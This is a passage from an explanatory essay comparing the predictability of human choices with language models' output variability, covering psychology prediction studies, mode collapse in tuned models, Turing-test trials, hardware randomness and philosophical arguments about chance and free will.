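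The researchers gave the same people the survey again two weeks later, and the participants repeated their earlier answers only about 81% of the time. The simulations were therefore about 85% as accurate as the people themselves (69 / 81), which is the figure the paper emphasises. A person's own consistency is a useful standard because someone who changes their answer for no apparent reason is hard for anyone else to predict. But survey answers partly reflect stable opinions and background, and the simulations predicted choices in economic games less accurately.

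Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a single model to predict people's choices in many kinds of psychology experiment. They started with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on written records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling games, memory tests and trial-and-error learning tasks. For each choice, Centaur takes as input a description of the experiment and what the person has done so far, then gives a probability for each possible next response.

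Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had kept out of the training. They used negative log-likelihood, a measure that is higher, and so worse, when a model gives a low probability to what the person did. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur therefore typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 0.64 (e^−0.44), and the psychologists' models about 0.57. A model that gave two options equal odds would get 0.5, though some experiments offered more than two. Centaur is clearly better than the earlier models, but a good deal of uncertainty remains about each choice.

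Centaur also predicted choices in some experiments that were not in its training data. It did well when a familiar task's story was about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a gambling game had three options instead of two. On questions based on a law-school admission test, it scored 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92. But if those questions had five options, as is usual on that test, giving each option an equal chance would have scored 1.61. So Centaur may have beaten Llama there without predicting the answers well.

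To judge how much better a model could get, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that people's own inconsistency allows. For example, if 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose B, a predictor that knows nothing about the individuals can do no better than give those odds. The version of the Centaur paper published in *Nature* in 2025 includes such an estimate for two experiments, and Centaur exceeded the ceiling in both. This is possible because Centaur sees each person's earlier choices, so it can tell a cautious person from a bold one, which the estimate did not account for. A ceiling of this kind is therefore not a fixed limit on how predictable people are.

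In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that predicting behaviour does not explain it. They describe Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people remember or decide. They argue that with suitable training data, it could fit behaviour that no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, which a theory of memory should rule out.

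Binz and colleagues had tested whether Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. In a study of economic games, it correctly predicted human responses 64% of the time but an artificial agent's responses only 35% of the time. This shows that its training made it better at predicting people in particular, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what Centaur could learn from different data. The objection matters a great deal to psychologists who want to know how the mind works, but less to the question of how predictable people are, because a weather forecast can be accurate even if the forecaster can't explain it. Without a known mechanism, though, it is harder to tell in which new situations the predictions will fail.

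One way to find out is to test models in new situations. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine studies in which programmers answered questions about computer code. Its predictions were closer to the programmers' responses than Llama's were, and they depended less on seeing earlier responses. Something Centaur learned from simple laboratory tasks seems to carry over to the more complicated task of understanding code.

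### Brain activity before a decision

These predictors all used what people had said or done, but a neuroscientist can also look for signs of a decision in the brain before the person acts. In experiments published in 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a fast-moving clock hand when they first felt the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of activity, called the readiness potential, that began about half a second before the movement. People reported that the urge came only about a fifth of a second before the movement. Many readers concluded that the brain decides before the person does.

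Libet's method did not predict individual movements. The readiness potential is too faint to see clearly in a single recording, so he averaged about 40 recordings, each aligned with a movement that had already happened. The average can't show how often the same activity occurs without a movement.

*Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reports an attempt to predict individual choices. Fourteen people lay in a brain scanner and pressed a left or right button whenever they liked. A program trained on the same person's other trials predicted which button they would press, using brain activity from up to seven seconds before they were aware of deciding. It was right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

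It isn't clear that this activity was a decision. Lages and Jaworska (2012) showed that a program could reach similar accuracy in such tasks from the person's previous button presses alone. People are no better at choosing buttons at random than at playing matching pennies, so some of what the scanner detected may have been a trace of earlier choices or a slight preference for one button.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) offered a different explanation of Libet's result in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*. They suggested that brain activity drifts up and down at random, and that when someone has no particular reason to move at one moment instead of another, they move when the drift crosses a threshold. Looking back from the crossing, one would find that activity rose just before it, just as a share price that moves entirely at random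 will have risen in the days before a record high. On this view, the early part of the readiness potential does not result from a decision already made.

The model fitted the shape of the readiness potential and the times that people waited before moving. It also made a new prediction, which the experiment confirmed: when a click tells people to move at once, they respond fastest if their brain activity already happens to be close to the threshold. The model doesn't show that the drift is truly random, since unseen deterministic causes could produce it too.

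Random brain activity may help explain other choices too. *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) shows how random firing in a network of neurons before the options appear can tilt the decision that follows, making it partly predictable. *There Is No Free Won't* reports that earlier brain activity also predicts decisions to hold back, and suggests that random background fluctuations may be part of the cause. This challenges Libet's idea that people might still be able to veto an action at the last moment. If noise does influence these choices, someone who can measure it before it takes effect can partly predict a choice that would be unpredictable from behaviour alone.

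### Which acts can be foreseen, and by whom

The table compares the results. The last column matters as much as the one before it, because a high score is unimpressive if a simple guess does nearly as well.

| What the predictor tries to foresee | What the predictor has | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move in matching pennies | A few recent rounds, stored in relays | 53% right | 50% by guessing |
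| Left or right button | A brain scan from seconds earlier | About 60% right | 50% by guessing |
| Answer to a survey question | A two-hour interview | About 69% right | 81% for the person's own answers two weeks apart |
| Location in a given hour | Three months of phone records | At most about 93% right | About 70% for the usual place at that hour |
| School grades at age 15 | Thousands of facts up to age nine | R² of about 0.2 | 0 for giving everyone the average |

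People are most predictable when they follow a routine, which a predictor can detect from good records without access to their brains. They are much less predictable when nothing favours one option over another, as with the two buttons, or when many later events can affect the outcome, as with a child's grades. Even people who are trying to be unpredictable leave patterns that a box of switches can detect, but the box wins only a few extra rounds in every hundred as a result.

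None of these predictors could run a copy of the person in advance, the way an engineer can run a copy of a program, so their errors can't show how much of human behaviour is due to chance and how much to unmeasured causes. A better scanner or a longer interview might reduce the errors. But no earlier measurement could predict noise that arises in a synapse at the moment of choice, unless that noise also has detectable causes.

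## Is a language model's variability like a person's?

People and language models both tend to say 7 when asked for a random number between 1 and 10, but researchers measure this apparently shared habit differently. They usually ask many people once each, but ask one model many times, starting a new conversation each time.

Three comparisons between human and model variability are easy to confuse. The simplest is between one person and one model that both answer the same question repeatedly. Another is between the answers of a whole population and a large pool of model answers. The hardest involves history, because yesterday's events have changed the person who answers today, while most models start every conversation from the same state.

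### One model, many answers

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) recounts a study in which the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. When they combined the answers with those from three earlier studies, 28.4% of the 1,770 people had chosen 7. They suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous. That rules out 0 and 1, which are at one end of the range, and perhaps 5, which is in the middle. Of the remaining digits, only 7 is neither even nor a multiple of 3.

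Ansari then tested 18 families of language models by asking them for random numbers in ranges from 1–5 to 1–100. In most earlier studies, researchers asked a model many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities, so the results have no sampling error. The probability of "17", for instance, is the probability that the model writes 17 and then stops.

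Most of these families have a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a tuned version, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The table shows five of the 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, for numbers from 1 to 30. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely. It is 0 for an even spread and 0.967 for a model that always gives the same number.

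| Model | Base favourite | Tuned favourite | Base distance | Tuned distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 17 | 0.135 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 | 15 | 0.445 | 0.960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 14 | 0.107 | 0.623 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19 | 17 | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 17 | 17 | 0.145 | 0.260 |

In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly than the base model. The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of more than 99.9%, so it was almost certain to answer 17 even at a temperature of 1. The base OLMo model gave its most likely number 4.5%, about 1.4 times the 3.3% that an even spread would give. People in Kubovy and Psotka's data chose 7 about 2.8 times as often as an even spread would predict, so a stranger would find the base OLMo model harder to guess than a person. The largest models in these pairs had about 8 billion weights, so the figures may not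 hold for much bigger commercial models.

The tuned models shared some favourites. Their top answer for 1–10 was 7 in 28 of 33 tests, and their top answer for 1–5 was 3 in 30 of 33. They had no common favourite for 1–100, though 42 came first most often. They almost never gave the lowest or highest number in the range and, unlike the base models, they avoided multiples of 10. Kubovy and Psotka's explanation doesn't cover round numbers, but people may well avoid them too. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) cites a YouTube channel's informal poll of 200,000 people, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices from 1 to 100. Tuned models therefore seem to avoid much the same numbers as people, but their choices are far more concentrated.

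Coin flips give a similar result. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked several models to flip a fair coin. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4 answered heads 89% of the time, and Llama 3 did so every time. People also favour heads, but less strongly. About 80% of the sequences they make up begin with heads.

The researchers also asked for 20 flips at once. People switch sides on about 60% of flips, compared with 50% for a fair coin. Most of the models averaged about five switches in every eight flips, or roughly 71% of the seven chances to switch. A simple program then tried to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven. It was scored by its average squared error, which is 0.25 for a fair coin. Lower scores mean more predictable flips. The best score anyone has achieved on human sequences is slightly above 0.24, about what a forecaster would get by predicting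 a switch with 60% confidence and being right 60% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). Most models were more predictable than people, although GPT-3.5 at high temperatures was about as hard to predict. All of these models are old, but Ansari's more recent results support the same conclusion.

The models' bias towards switching may not have the same cause as the human one. When Llama 3 wrote its flips as letters with spaces between them, it switched 65% of the time. Without the spaces, it switched only 38% of the time, so the bias reversed. Leaving out the spaces seems very unlikely to reverse a person's bias.

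A model's answers also change when it can see its earlier ones. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), models wrote ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in a single reply. Together, these numbers were more evenly spread than the ones the models gave in separate conversations, partly because the models avoided repeats. Avoiding repeats isn't random, since ten independent draws from 11 numbers contain at least one repeat more than 99% of the time. People who remember their previous answers make the same kind of mistake.

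### One model, or several, against a crowd

In a word association test, a researcher gives a cue word and asks for the first word that comes to mind. A model's answers can then be compared with a population's. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that people, as a group, gave an average of 38.4 different answers to each cue. In 100 attempts per cue, a Mistral model gave 14.5 different answers, a Llama model 6.8 and a Qwen model 1.4.

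One model's answers vary less than a crowd's, but one person's might too, so a fairer test compares many different models with many people. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people the same creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for a fork or listing ten unrelated words. Individually, the models did at least as well as the people. But the models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, even when the comparison included only one model from each of seven developers.

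*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this effect. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked, such as for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured similarity with a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A score of 1 means that two lists point in exactly the same direction. Answers from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word.

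As a reference point for these scores, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller than it first appeared.

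The critics also point out that the study had no human answers for comparison. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so the models may just reflect what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because they suspected language models had written most of them.

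Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, compared models with people directly. They asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors, some with help from AI and some without. Three models then did the same tasks while playing each participant, based on details such as age, education and first language. Every pool of model answers was less varied than every human pool, even the one from people who had taken their ideas from AI. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working without AI. This is the most direct evidence that models have less variety than a human population, though it covers only metaphors and comes from a preprint whose simulations were not preregistered.

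However, *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) found that texts by four GPT models had a more varied vocabulary than texts by people. Both findings can be true, because each of a thousand essays can use many different words even if all the essays make the same point.

### Why tuning narrows the answers

Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", because the answers collapse onto the most common one. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer what is familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that raters tend to favour answers that the base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

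Even a mild preference for familiar answers can have a large effect. A common training method rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best result multiplies each answer's original probability p by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If familiarity adds a·log p to the reward, the new probability is proportional to p^(1 + a/β). Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a/β is 2. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A temperature of one third would have the same effect, but here training builds the narrowing into the model, and the user's temperature setting applies on top of it.

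Measurements support part of this account. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that a model kept its variety when trained on example answers but lost it when trained on preferences. After preference training, all of a model's answers meant much the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in one test.

But a taste for the familiar can't be the whole explanation. If tuning only strengthened the base model's existing tendencies, the number it gave most often would stay the same, and that happened in only three of Ansari's 15 pairs. (The base models got a slightly different prompt, with two worked examples.) The training texts can also introduce new patterns. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its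 later training data. Narrowing isn't inevitable either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models produce more variety than the texts they are meant to imitate.

### Attempts to restore variety

Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, and this works fairly well for single words. At a temperature of 2, the Mistral model in the word-association study gave 33.8 different answers per cue, close to the human 38.4, though Qwen still gave only 2.6. Longer texts tend to become incoherent before they become as varied as human writing. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, variety rose with temperature but levelled off below that of the least varied human pool, except with GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 2, when about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

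Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which removes tokens that are much less likely than the top one and so allows a higher temperature. Even so, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so we can infer little about other methods from its failure.

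Rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, gave better results. Among the answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective wordings. The number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Other methods work on the models themselves. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts a model's weights. When the unmodified models listed unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers on average, and the adjustment cut this by about 10 percentage points. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) uses a tuned model to select among candidates, which keeps nearly all of the base model's variety. Another method, verbalized sampling, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic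 AI* (2026), needs no new training. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

### A person remembers the first trial

Someone who has just answered 7 remembers it when asked again, and may repeat 7 to be consistent or choose another number for a change. A thousand requests to one person therefore produce a single history, in which each answer can depend on all the earlier ones, and nobody can restart that person to collect a second.

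When a language model's weights are frozen, an experimenter can separate the effect of chance from the effect of earlier events. Each new conversation starts from the same state, so a thousand separate requests with the same prompt are a thousand draws from one set of probabilities. Ansari could calculate those probabilities without making any draws. An experimenter can also repeat a conversation up to a certain point, change one sentence and see what difference it makes. When people in the survey experiment described earlier changed their answers after two weeks, nobody could tell how much was due to chance and how much to what had happened in between.

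Memory makes a language model's variability more like a person's. Some agents save notes about past conversations and add them to the model's input in later ones. Suppose two copies of the same agent plan dinners for different families. After a year, one has a note that the children hate fish and the other has a note about a nut allergy. They will now respond differently to the same request, and their suggestions will be harder to predict for someone who can't read the notes. But the weights haven't changed, so an engineer who keeps daily copies of the notes can restore either agent to any earlier day and run that day again.

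A model that keeps learning changes more deeply, because its weights change too. Copies that learn from different users could give different answers even to identical text with no notes attached. The training experiments described earlier suggest that small differences can matter, since changing one weight at the start produced a different network. Its history would make such a model an individual, but engineers could still rerun it if they had saved its weights as well as its notes, and they routinely make such copies.

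It isn't clear how different such individuals would become. Dong and Yakura gave each simulated writer a different background, and the answers still varied less than people's. But a few personal details are a poor substitute for years of separate experience, which their experiment did not test. Wenger and Kenett's models were trained separately and still gave similar answers. Separate histories may not produce much individuality if they consist largely of the same text.

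### Can judges tell the difference?

In Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games with students and online workers, in which the judge talked to both at once for up to five minutes. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it was instructed to act as a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture. They picked Llama 3.1 405B in 56% with similar instructions. Without the character, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for Llama. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games.

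Other trials of whether people can tell a machine from a person give mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a small trial in Finland, judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. In *Who are you?* (2026), over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when the partner was a bot. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) set no time limit. Participants took more than five minutes, and only one mistook the model for the human, which suggests that short games favour the machine. Speech also seems to help judges, who classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly in *Human or Machine?* (2026).

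In a short typed chat, many people can't tell a well-instructed model from a person. This is evidence about appearances, and Jones and Bergen's set-up shows that similar behaviour can have very different causes. They instructed the model to leave out full stops and keep most replies under five words. Their software used a formula to delay each message by a partly random time, imitating the pauses a person makes while thinking and typing.

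The game also can't show how narrow a model's answers are. Each judge in the study played four rounds but met each model in the role of the shy 19-year-old only once, and the character may be convincing in a single conversation. Someone who read a hundred of the transcripts might notice that the 19-year-old was the same character in all of them.

### Who is harder to predict?

When asked repeatedly to answer at random, today's tuned models are mostly more predictable than an individual person. Some base models are less predictable than people when choosing a single number. Any model that passes the request to a good random number generator will also be much less predictable than people. These comparisons assume that the observer doesn't know the seed.

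As a group, people are less predictable than tuned models. The evidence is strongest for creative tasks such as metaphors and word association, and the difference holds even when the models come from several companies.

A model's variability cannot be compared with a person's when past experience affects their answers. Researchers can repeatedly restart a model from the same state and measure how much its answers vary, but they cannot return a person to the same state to take the same measurement. That human measurement would still be missing if the model had a memory or kept learning.

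## Would adding true randomness make a machine choose as people do?

Language models usually choose their tokens using pseudo-random numbers, so anyone who has the seed and can reproduce the arithmetic can predict every answer. Nobody has a comparable seed for predicting a person's choices. The simplest way to remove this difference is to take the random numbers from a physical process, as Turing suggested doing with radium.

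### How a chip produces random bits

Ordinary logic gates keep voltages out of the forbidden zone between 0 and 1. A hardware random number generator can instead put a circuit in that zone and let noise push it out. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* (2012) explains how Intel did this in a processor it released that year. The generator is built around a latch, a small memory circuit that can rest at either 0 or 1. When a control signal releases the latch, it balances briefly between the two until thermal noise, the random motion of electrons in a warm material, tips it one way or the other. A real latch is never perfectly balanced, so a feedback circuit nudges it towards 0 after each 1 and towards 1 after each 0. The latch produces about three billion bits a second.

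Engineers use other physical sources of randomness too. McKay (2026), in slides for the US standards agency NIST, lists ring oscillators, which are loops of inverters whose signal goes round at a slightly irregular pace. A quantum generator may send single photons to a half-silvered mirror and record a 1 for each photon that passes through and a 0 for each that bounces off. On the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determines which will happen, though some other interpretations are deterministic.

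The raw bits are rarely fair. Suppose a device produces a 1 with probability 0.6. The mathematician John von Neumann's remedy was to take the bits in pairs, discard 00 and 11, and keep the first bit of each remaining pair. The pairs 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the bits kept are 0 and 1 equally often. This works only if each bit is independent of the one before, which isn't true of Intel's latch because of the feedback. Intel's chips instead use an encryption method to compress many mediocre bits into fewer good ones. In the current design, 512 raw bits become 128 (Intel, 2025).

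The chip then uses those 128 bits to seed a deterministic generator, which can produce up to 1,022 numbers before it needs a new seed. So a program that requests a random number from the chip normally gets a pseudo-random one, generated from a truly random seed that changes often. A separate instruction gives programs random seeds that come more directly from the noise.

### Turing's random-number instruction

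Turing had already tried something similar. At his request, the Ferranti Mark 1, the first general-purpose computer on the market, had an instruction that took random digits from a noise source. According to Our Computer Heritage's *Instruction set for the Ferranti Mark I computer* (2024), the instruction produced 20 binary digits in 5.8 milliseconds, about six times as long as most instructions took. The University of Manchester received the first Mark 1 in February 1951, three months before Turing's radio talk, according to the university's *The Ferranti Mark 1*.

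In *Miscellaneous special functions*, a chapter of the manual he wrote for the machine, Turing explained that the state of the machine at one step normally determines its state at the next. The new instruction broke this rule and made the machine "stochastic". He suggested using it for calculations about chance. In his example, a man in New York chooses a direction at random at each street corner, and the machine has to find the probability that he will return to his starting point before he has walked twenty blocks. (The exact answer is a little under one half.)

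According to the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, quoted in *Computers, Randomness, and Alan Turing* (Petzold, 2007), the numbers turned out to be not very random, and programmers found it hard to track down mistakes in a program that did something different each time it ran. They stopped using the instruction, and Ferranti left it out of the next version of the machine.

In his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, "though I would not use this phrase myself" (Turing).

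### Replacing a language model's generator

If engineers replace a language model's pseudo-random generator with a quantum source but keep the weights, prompt and temperature the same, the model in the earlier dinner example still gives "fish" a probability of 0.67, "lamb" 0.24 and "soup" 0.09. A number such as 0.70 selects "lamb" whether it comes from a formula and a seed or from a series of photons.

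If the old generator was cryptographically secure, nobody reading the answers could tell that anything had changed. A generator is secure in this sense if no feasible computation can distinguish its output from truly random bits noticeably better than guessing, unless the seed is known. The same then holds for text that a model writes with the generator:

1. Suppose there were a feasible test that could tell answers written with the old generator from answers written with the quantum source.
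2. Someone with a long string of bits of unknown origin could feed it to the model as its random numbers, and apply the test to the text that came out.
3. The result would show whether the bits came from the old generator or from true chance. Running a language model is a feasible computation, so this would be a feasible way to distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption that the generator was secure.

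The argument covers every feasible test, including a long conversation with a suspicious judge. It doesn't cover someone with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible seed. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ seeds of 128 bits, and a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an attacker who could perform 2⁹⁶ encryptions would have about a one in four billion chance of defeating a generator of this strength. Nobody has proved that any generator is secure, but cryptographers trust the good ones because years of attempts to break them have failed.

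Many everyday random number generators are not secure. Intel warns that after seeing 624 outputs of the popular Mersenne Twister generator, an attacker can predict all the rest. Someone reading a chatbot's answers sees only the tokens, and each token gives only a range for the random number that selected it, so prediction would be harder but perhaps not impossible. Poor seeds are also a danger. According to Electronic Design, a one-line change to a random number generator weakened every OpenSSL key created on Debian and Ubuntu computers from September 2006 to May 2008.

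The swap does matter to anyone who holds the seed, who could use the old generator to work out an answer in advance or replay it later. A physical source has no seed, and Barker and colleagues explain that even learning its internal state reveals a few bits at most, just as seeing the dice on the table doesn't help a player predict the next throw. An engineer could still record the quantum source's numbers and replay an answer with them, but could no longer run a copy of the model ahead of time to see what the original will write.

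Switching to true randomness doesn't change the probabilities, though, and those probabilities made tuned models easier to guess than people. The tuned Gemma model would still answer 17 more than 99.9% of the time if photons made the draw. At a temperature of zero, the switch would make no difference.

### A program that takes numbers from a fly

One experiment seems to contradict this. In *FlyAI*, Matthies, Schlonsak and colleagues (2024) used a living fly as a random number generator for a program that plays Gobang, a board game won by getting five pieces in a row. They kept the fly in a box, disturbed it with a fan, and filmed its response. A program then turned the direction and length of its flight into a number from 0 to 49.

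The original Gobang program looks several moves ahead and plays the move with the best score. The researchers used random numbers to disturb this process in two ways. One was to vary how far ahead the program looked, and the other was to make it sometimes play a lower-scoring move. They tested four modified versions in 500 games each against the original:

| Disturbance | Source of the numbers | Games won |
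|---|---|---|
| Search depth only | Python's pseudo-random generator | 61% |
| Choice of move only | Python's pseudo-random generator | 59% |
| Both | Python's pseudo-random generator | 34% |
| Both | The fly | 68% |

The gap between 34% and 68% is far too large to be luck, but the fly and the Python generator also differed in how often they produced each number. Each of the 50 numbers should appear 21 times on average in 1,050 samples. The paper's statistics, which seem to describe these counts, give a median of 21.5 for Python and only 4 for the fly, so a few numbers must have made up most of the fly's output. If those numbers happened to make the program search deeper or choose its best moves, it would have won more games for that reason alone. The researchers could have checked this by giving the program pseudo-random numbers with the same uneven frequencies.

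The experiment also didn't measure unpredictability, because Matthies and colleagues counted wins and nobody tried to predict the program's moves. They expected the fly's unevenly distributed numbers to make the program less predictable, but such numbers are easier to guess than evenly distributed ones, as the game of matching pennies shows. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that a living source of randomness gives a program something that a formula can't.

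### The luck objection

Even if true randomness made a machine as hard to predict as a person, the machine might still not choose as a person does. Suppose Anna is torn between keeping a promise and breaking it, and a random event in her brain decides which she does. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks us to imagine that God rewinds the universe to just before such a decision and replays it a thousand times. Anna's reasons, memories and character are the same each time. If she keeps the promise in about half of the replays, nothing about her explains why she kept it in one and broke it in another. Whether she keeps it seems to be a matter of luck, and she has no more control over it than if someone had tossed a coin for her. Philosophers call this the luck objection.

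Engineers can return the language model that has a quantum source to the same state a thousand times, which nobody can do with Anna. The model will choose "lamb" in about 240 of those runs. Its weights explain that rate, but nothing in the model explains why any particular run produced "lamb".

Robert Kane, who believes that free will requires some undetermined choices, replies that Anna has her own reasons for both options and is trying to act on both. Whichever she does, she will have acted for reasons she accepts, so the act is her own even though it wasn't determined. This does distinguish her from a chess computer that occasionally plays a random move, since that move has no reasons behind it. But in Kane's account, Anna's reasons make the act her own, and a deterministic process could weigh reasons too. Chance explains only why the outcome wasn't fixed in advance, which fits Lloyd's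 remark that quantum mechanics adds randomness to decisions, not freedom.

### Chance proposes and the chooser selects

In two-stage theories, chance helps determine which options or considerations come to mind, and the person then selects among them for reasons. William James sketched the idea in the 1880s, and Daniel Dennett developed it in more detail in 1978. Someone deciding between two jobs might happen to think of the salary, the commute and an old friend who lives nearby, while another consideration never occurs to them. Once they have thought of enough, they decide based on what came to mind. Alfred Mele's version is similar, and he stresses that chance need not come between a person's best judgement and the decision.

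The biologist Martin Heisenberg argued in 2009 that even bacteria do something like this. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It swims for longer before tumbling when conditions are improving, so it gradually moves towards food without deliberating.

These theories weaken the luck objection, because the final selection is no longer random, but they don't remove it completely. If the old friend hadn't come to mind, the person might have taken the other job, and whether the friend came to mind was partly luck. Dennett, a compatibilist, later argued that a pseudo-random generator would supply considerations just as well as true chance.

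In 1950, Turing described a computer search with the same two stages. To find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, a program can try the numbers in order or at random until one works. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81, so chance affects how long the random search takes but not what it finds.

Some ways of using language models already have this form. A program draws several answers from a model, a second program scores them, and the user sees only the best. Suppose the model suggests dinners with the probabilities given earlier, and the scoring program prefers soup to lamb and lamb to fish. The chance that each becomes the final answer depends on how many suggestions the program draws:

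| Suggestions drawn | Fish | Lamb | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 10 | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| 50 | Almost 0% | 1% | 99% |

With one suggestion, the answer is most likely to be fish. With 50, it is almost always soup (1 − 0.91⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99), even though every suggestion is random. Someone who knows how the scoring program ranks the options will rarely predict the wrong answer. So a system can find options largely by chance and still select among them very predictably, as a person with firm preferences does.

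This resembles the two-stage account of human choice, but the selection stage is usually simpler. The scoring program applies a fixed standard set by its developers. Someone choosing a job can change their mind about what matters as they deliberate, and that may lead them to think of new options. Reasoning models come closer, since they can propose an idea, criticise it and try another within the same text. None of this requires true randomness, because the argument about swapping generators also applies to the suggestions.

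### Noise throughout the machine

In all these examples, chance enters the machine only where a programmer has added it. Some writers think minds need chance in more places than that. In *More thoughts on sentient computers*, Prisco (2023) describes his earlier view that sentience, which for him includes free will, depends on unpredictable quantum processes that cause random bit flips in the brain. On this view, computers can't be sentient because engineers build them to prevent or correct such flips. Prisco had since begun to revise this view, and thought free will might be compatible with determinism if we don't assume that the past alone determines the future.

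Engineers design computers to prevent random bit flips, but a programmer can put them back. A program can request bits from the chip's noise source and use them to flip any digit in its memory, as often as the programmer likes. This would probably not make the machine freer. In the 16-bit format that most language models use, a flip in the last digit changes a weight of 0.5 to about 0.504, which would hardly matter. A flip in the first digit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every answer. Animals seem to benefit from variability because their brains can regulate it, as the rats' brains did in the guessing game.

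Other engineers are building chips that compute with noise. Their basic element is often a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which keeps switching at random between 0 and 1. An input I controls how much of the time it spends at 1:

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I))

The p-bit spends half of its time at 1 when its input is 0, and about 88% when its input is 2. At a temperature of 1, softmax gives the same 88% probability to the higher-scoring of two tokens whose scores differ by 2. A p-bit therefore uses physical noise to make the same kind of choice that a language model's decoding program makes with a formula and a pseudo-random number. When engineers connect many p-bits so that each one's input depends on the others, the network samples from a complicated probability distribution.

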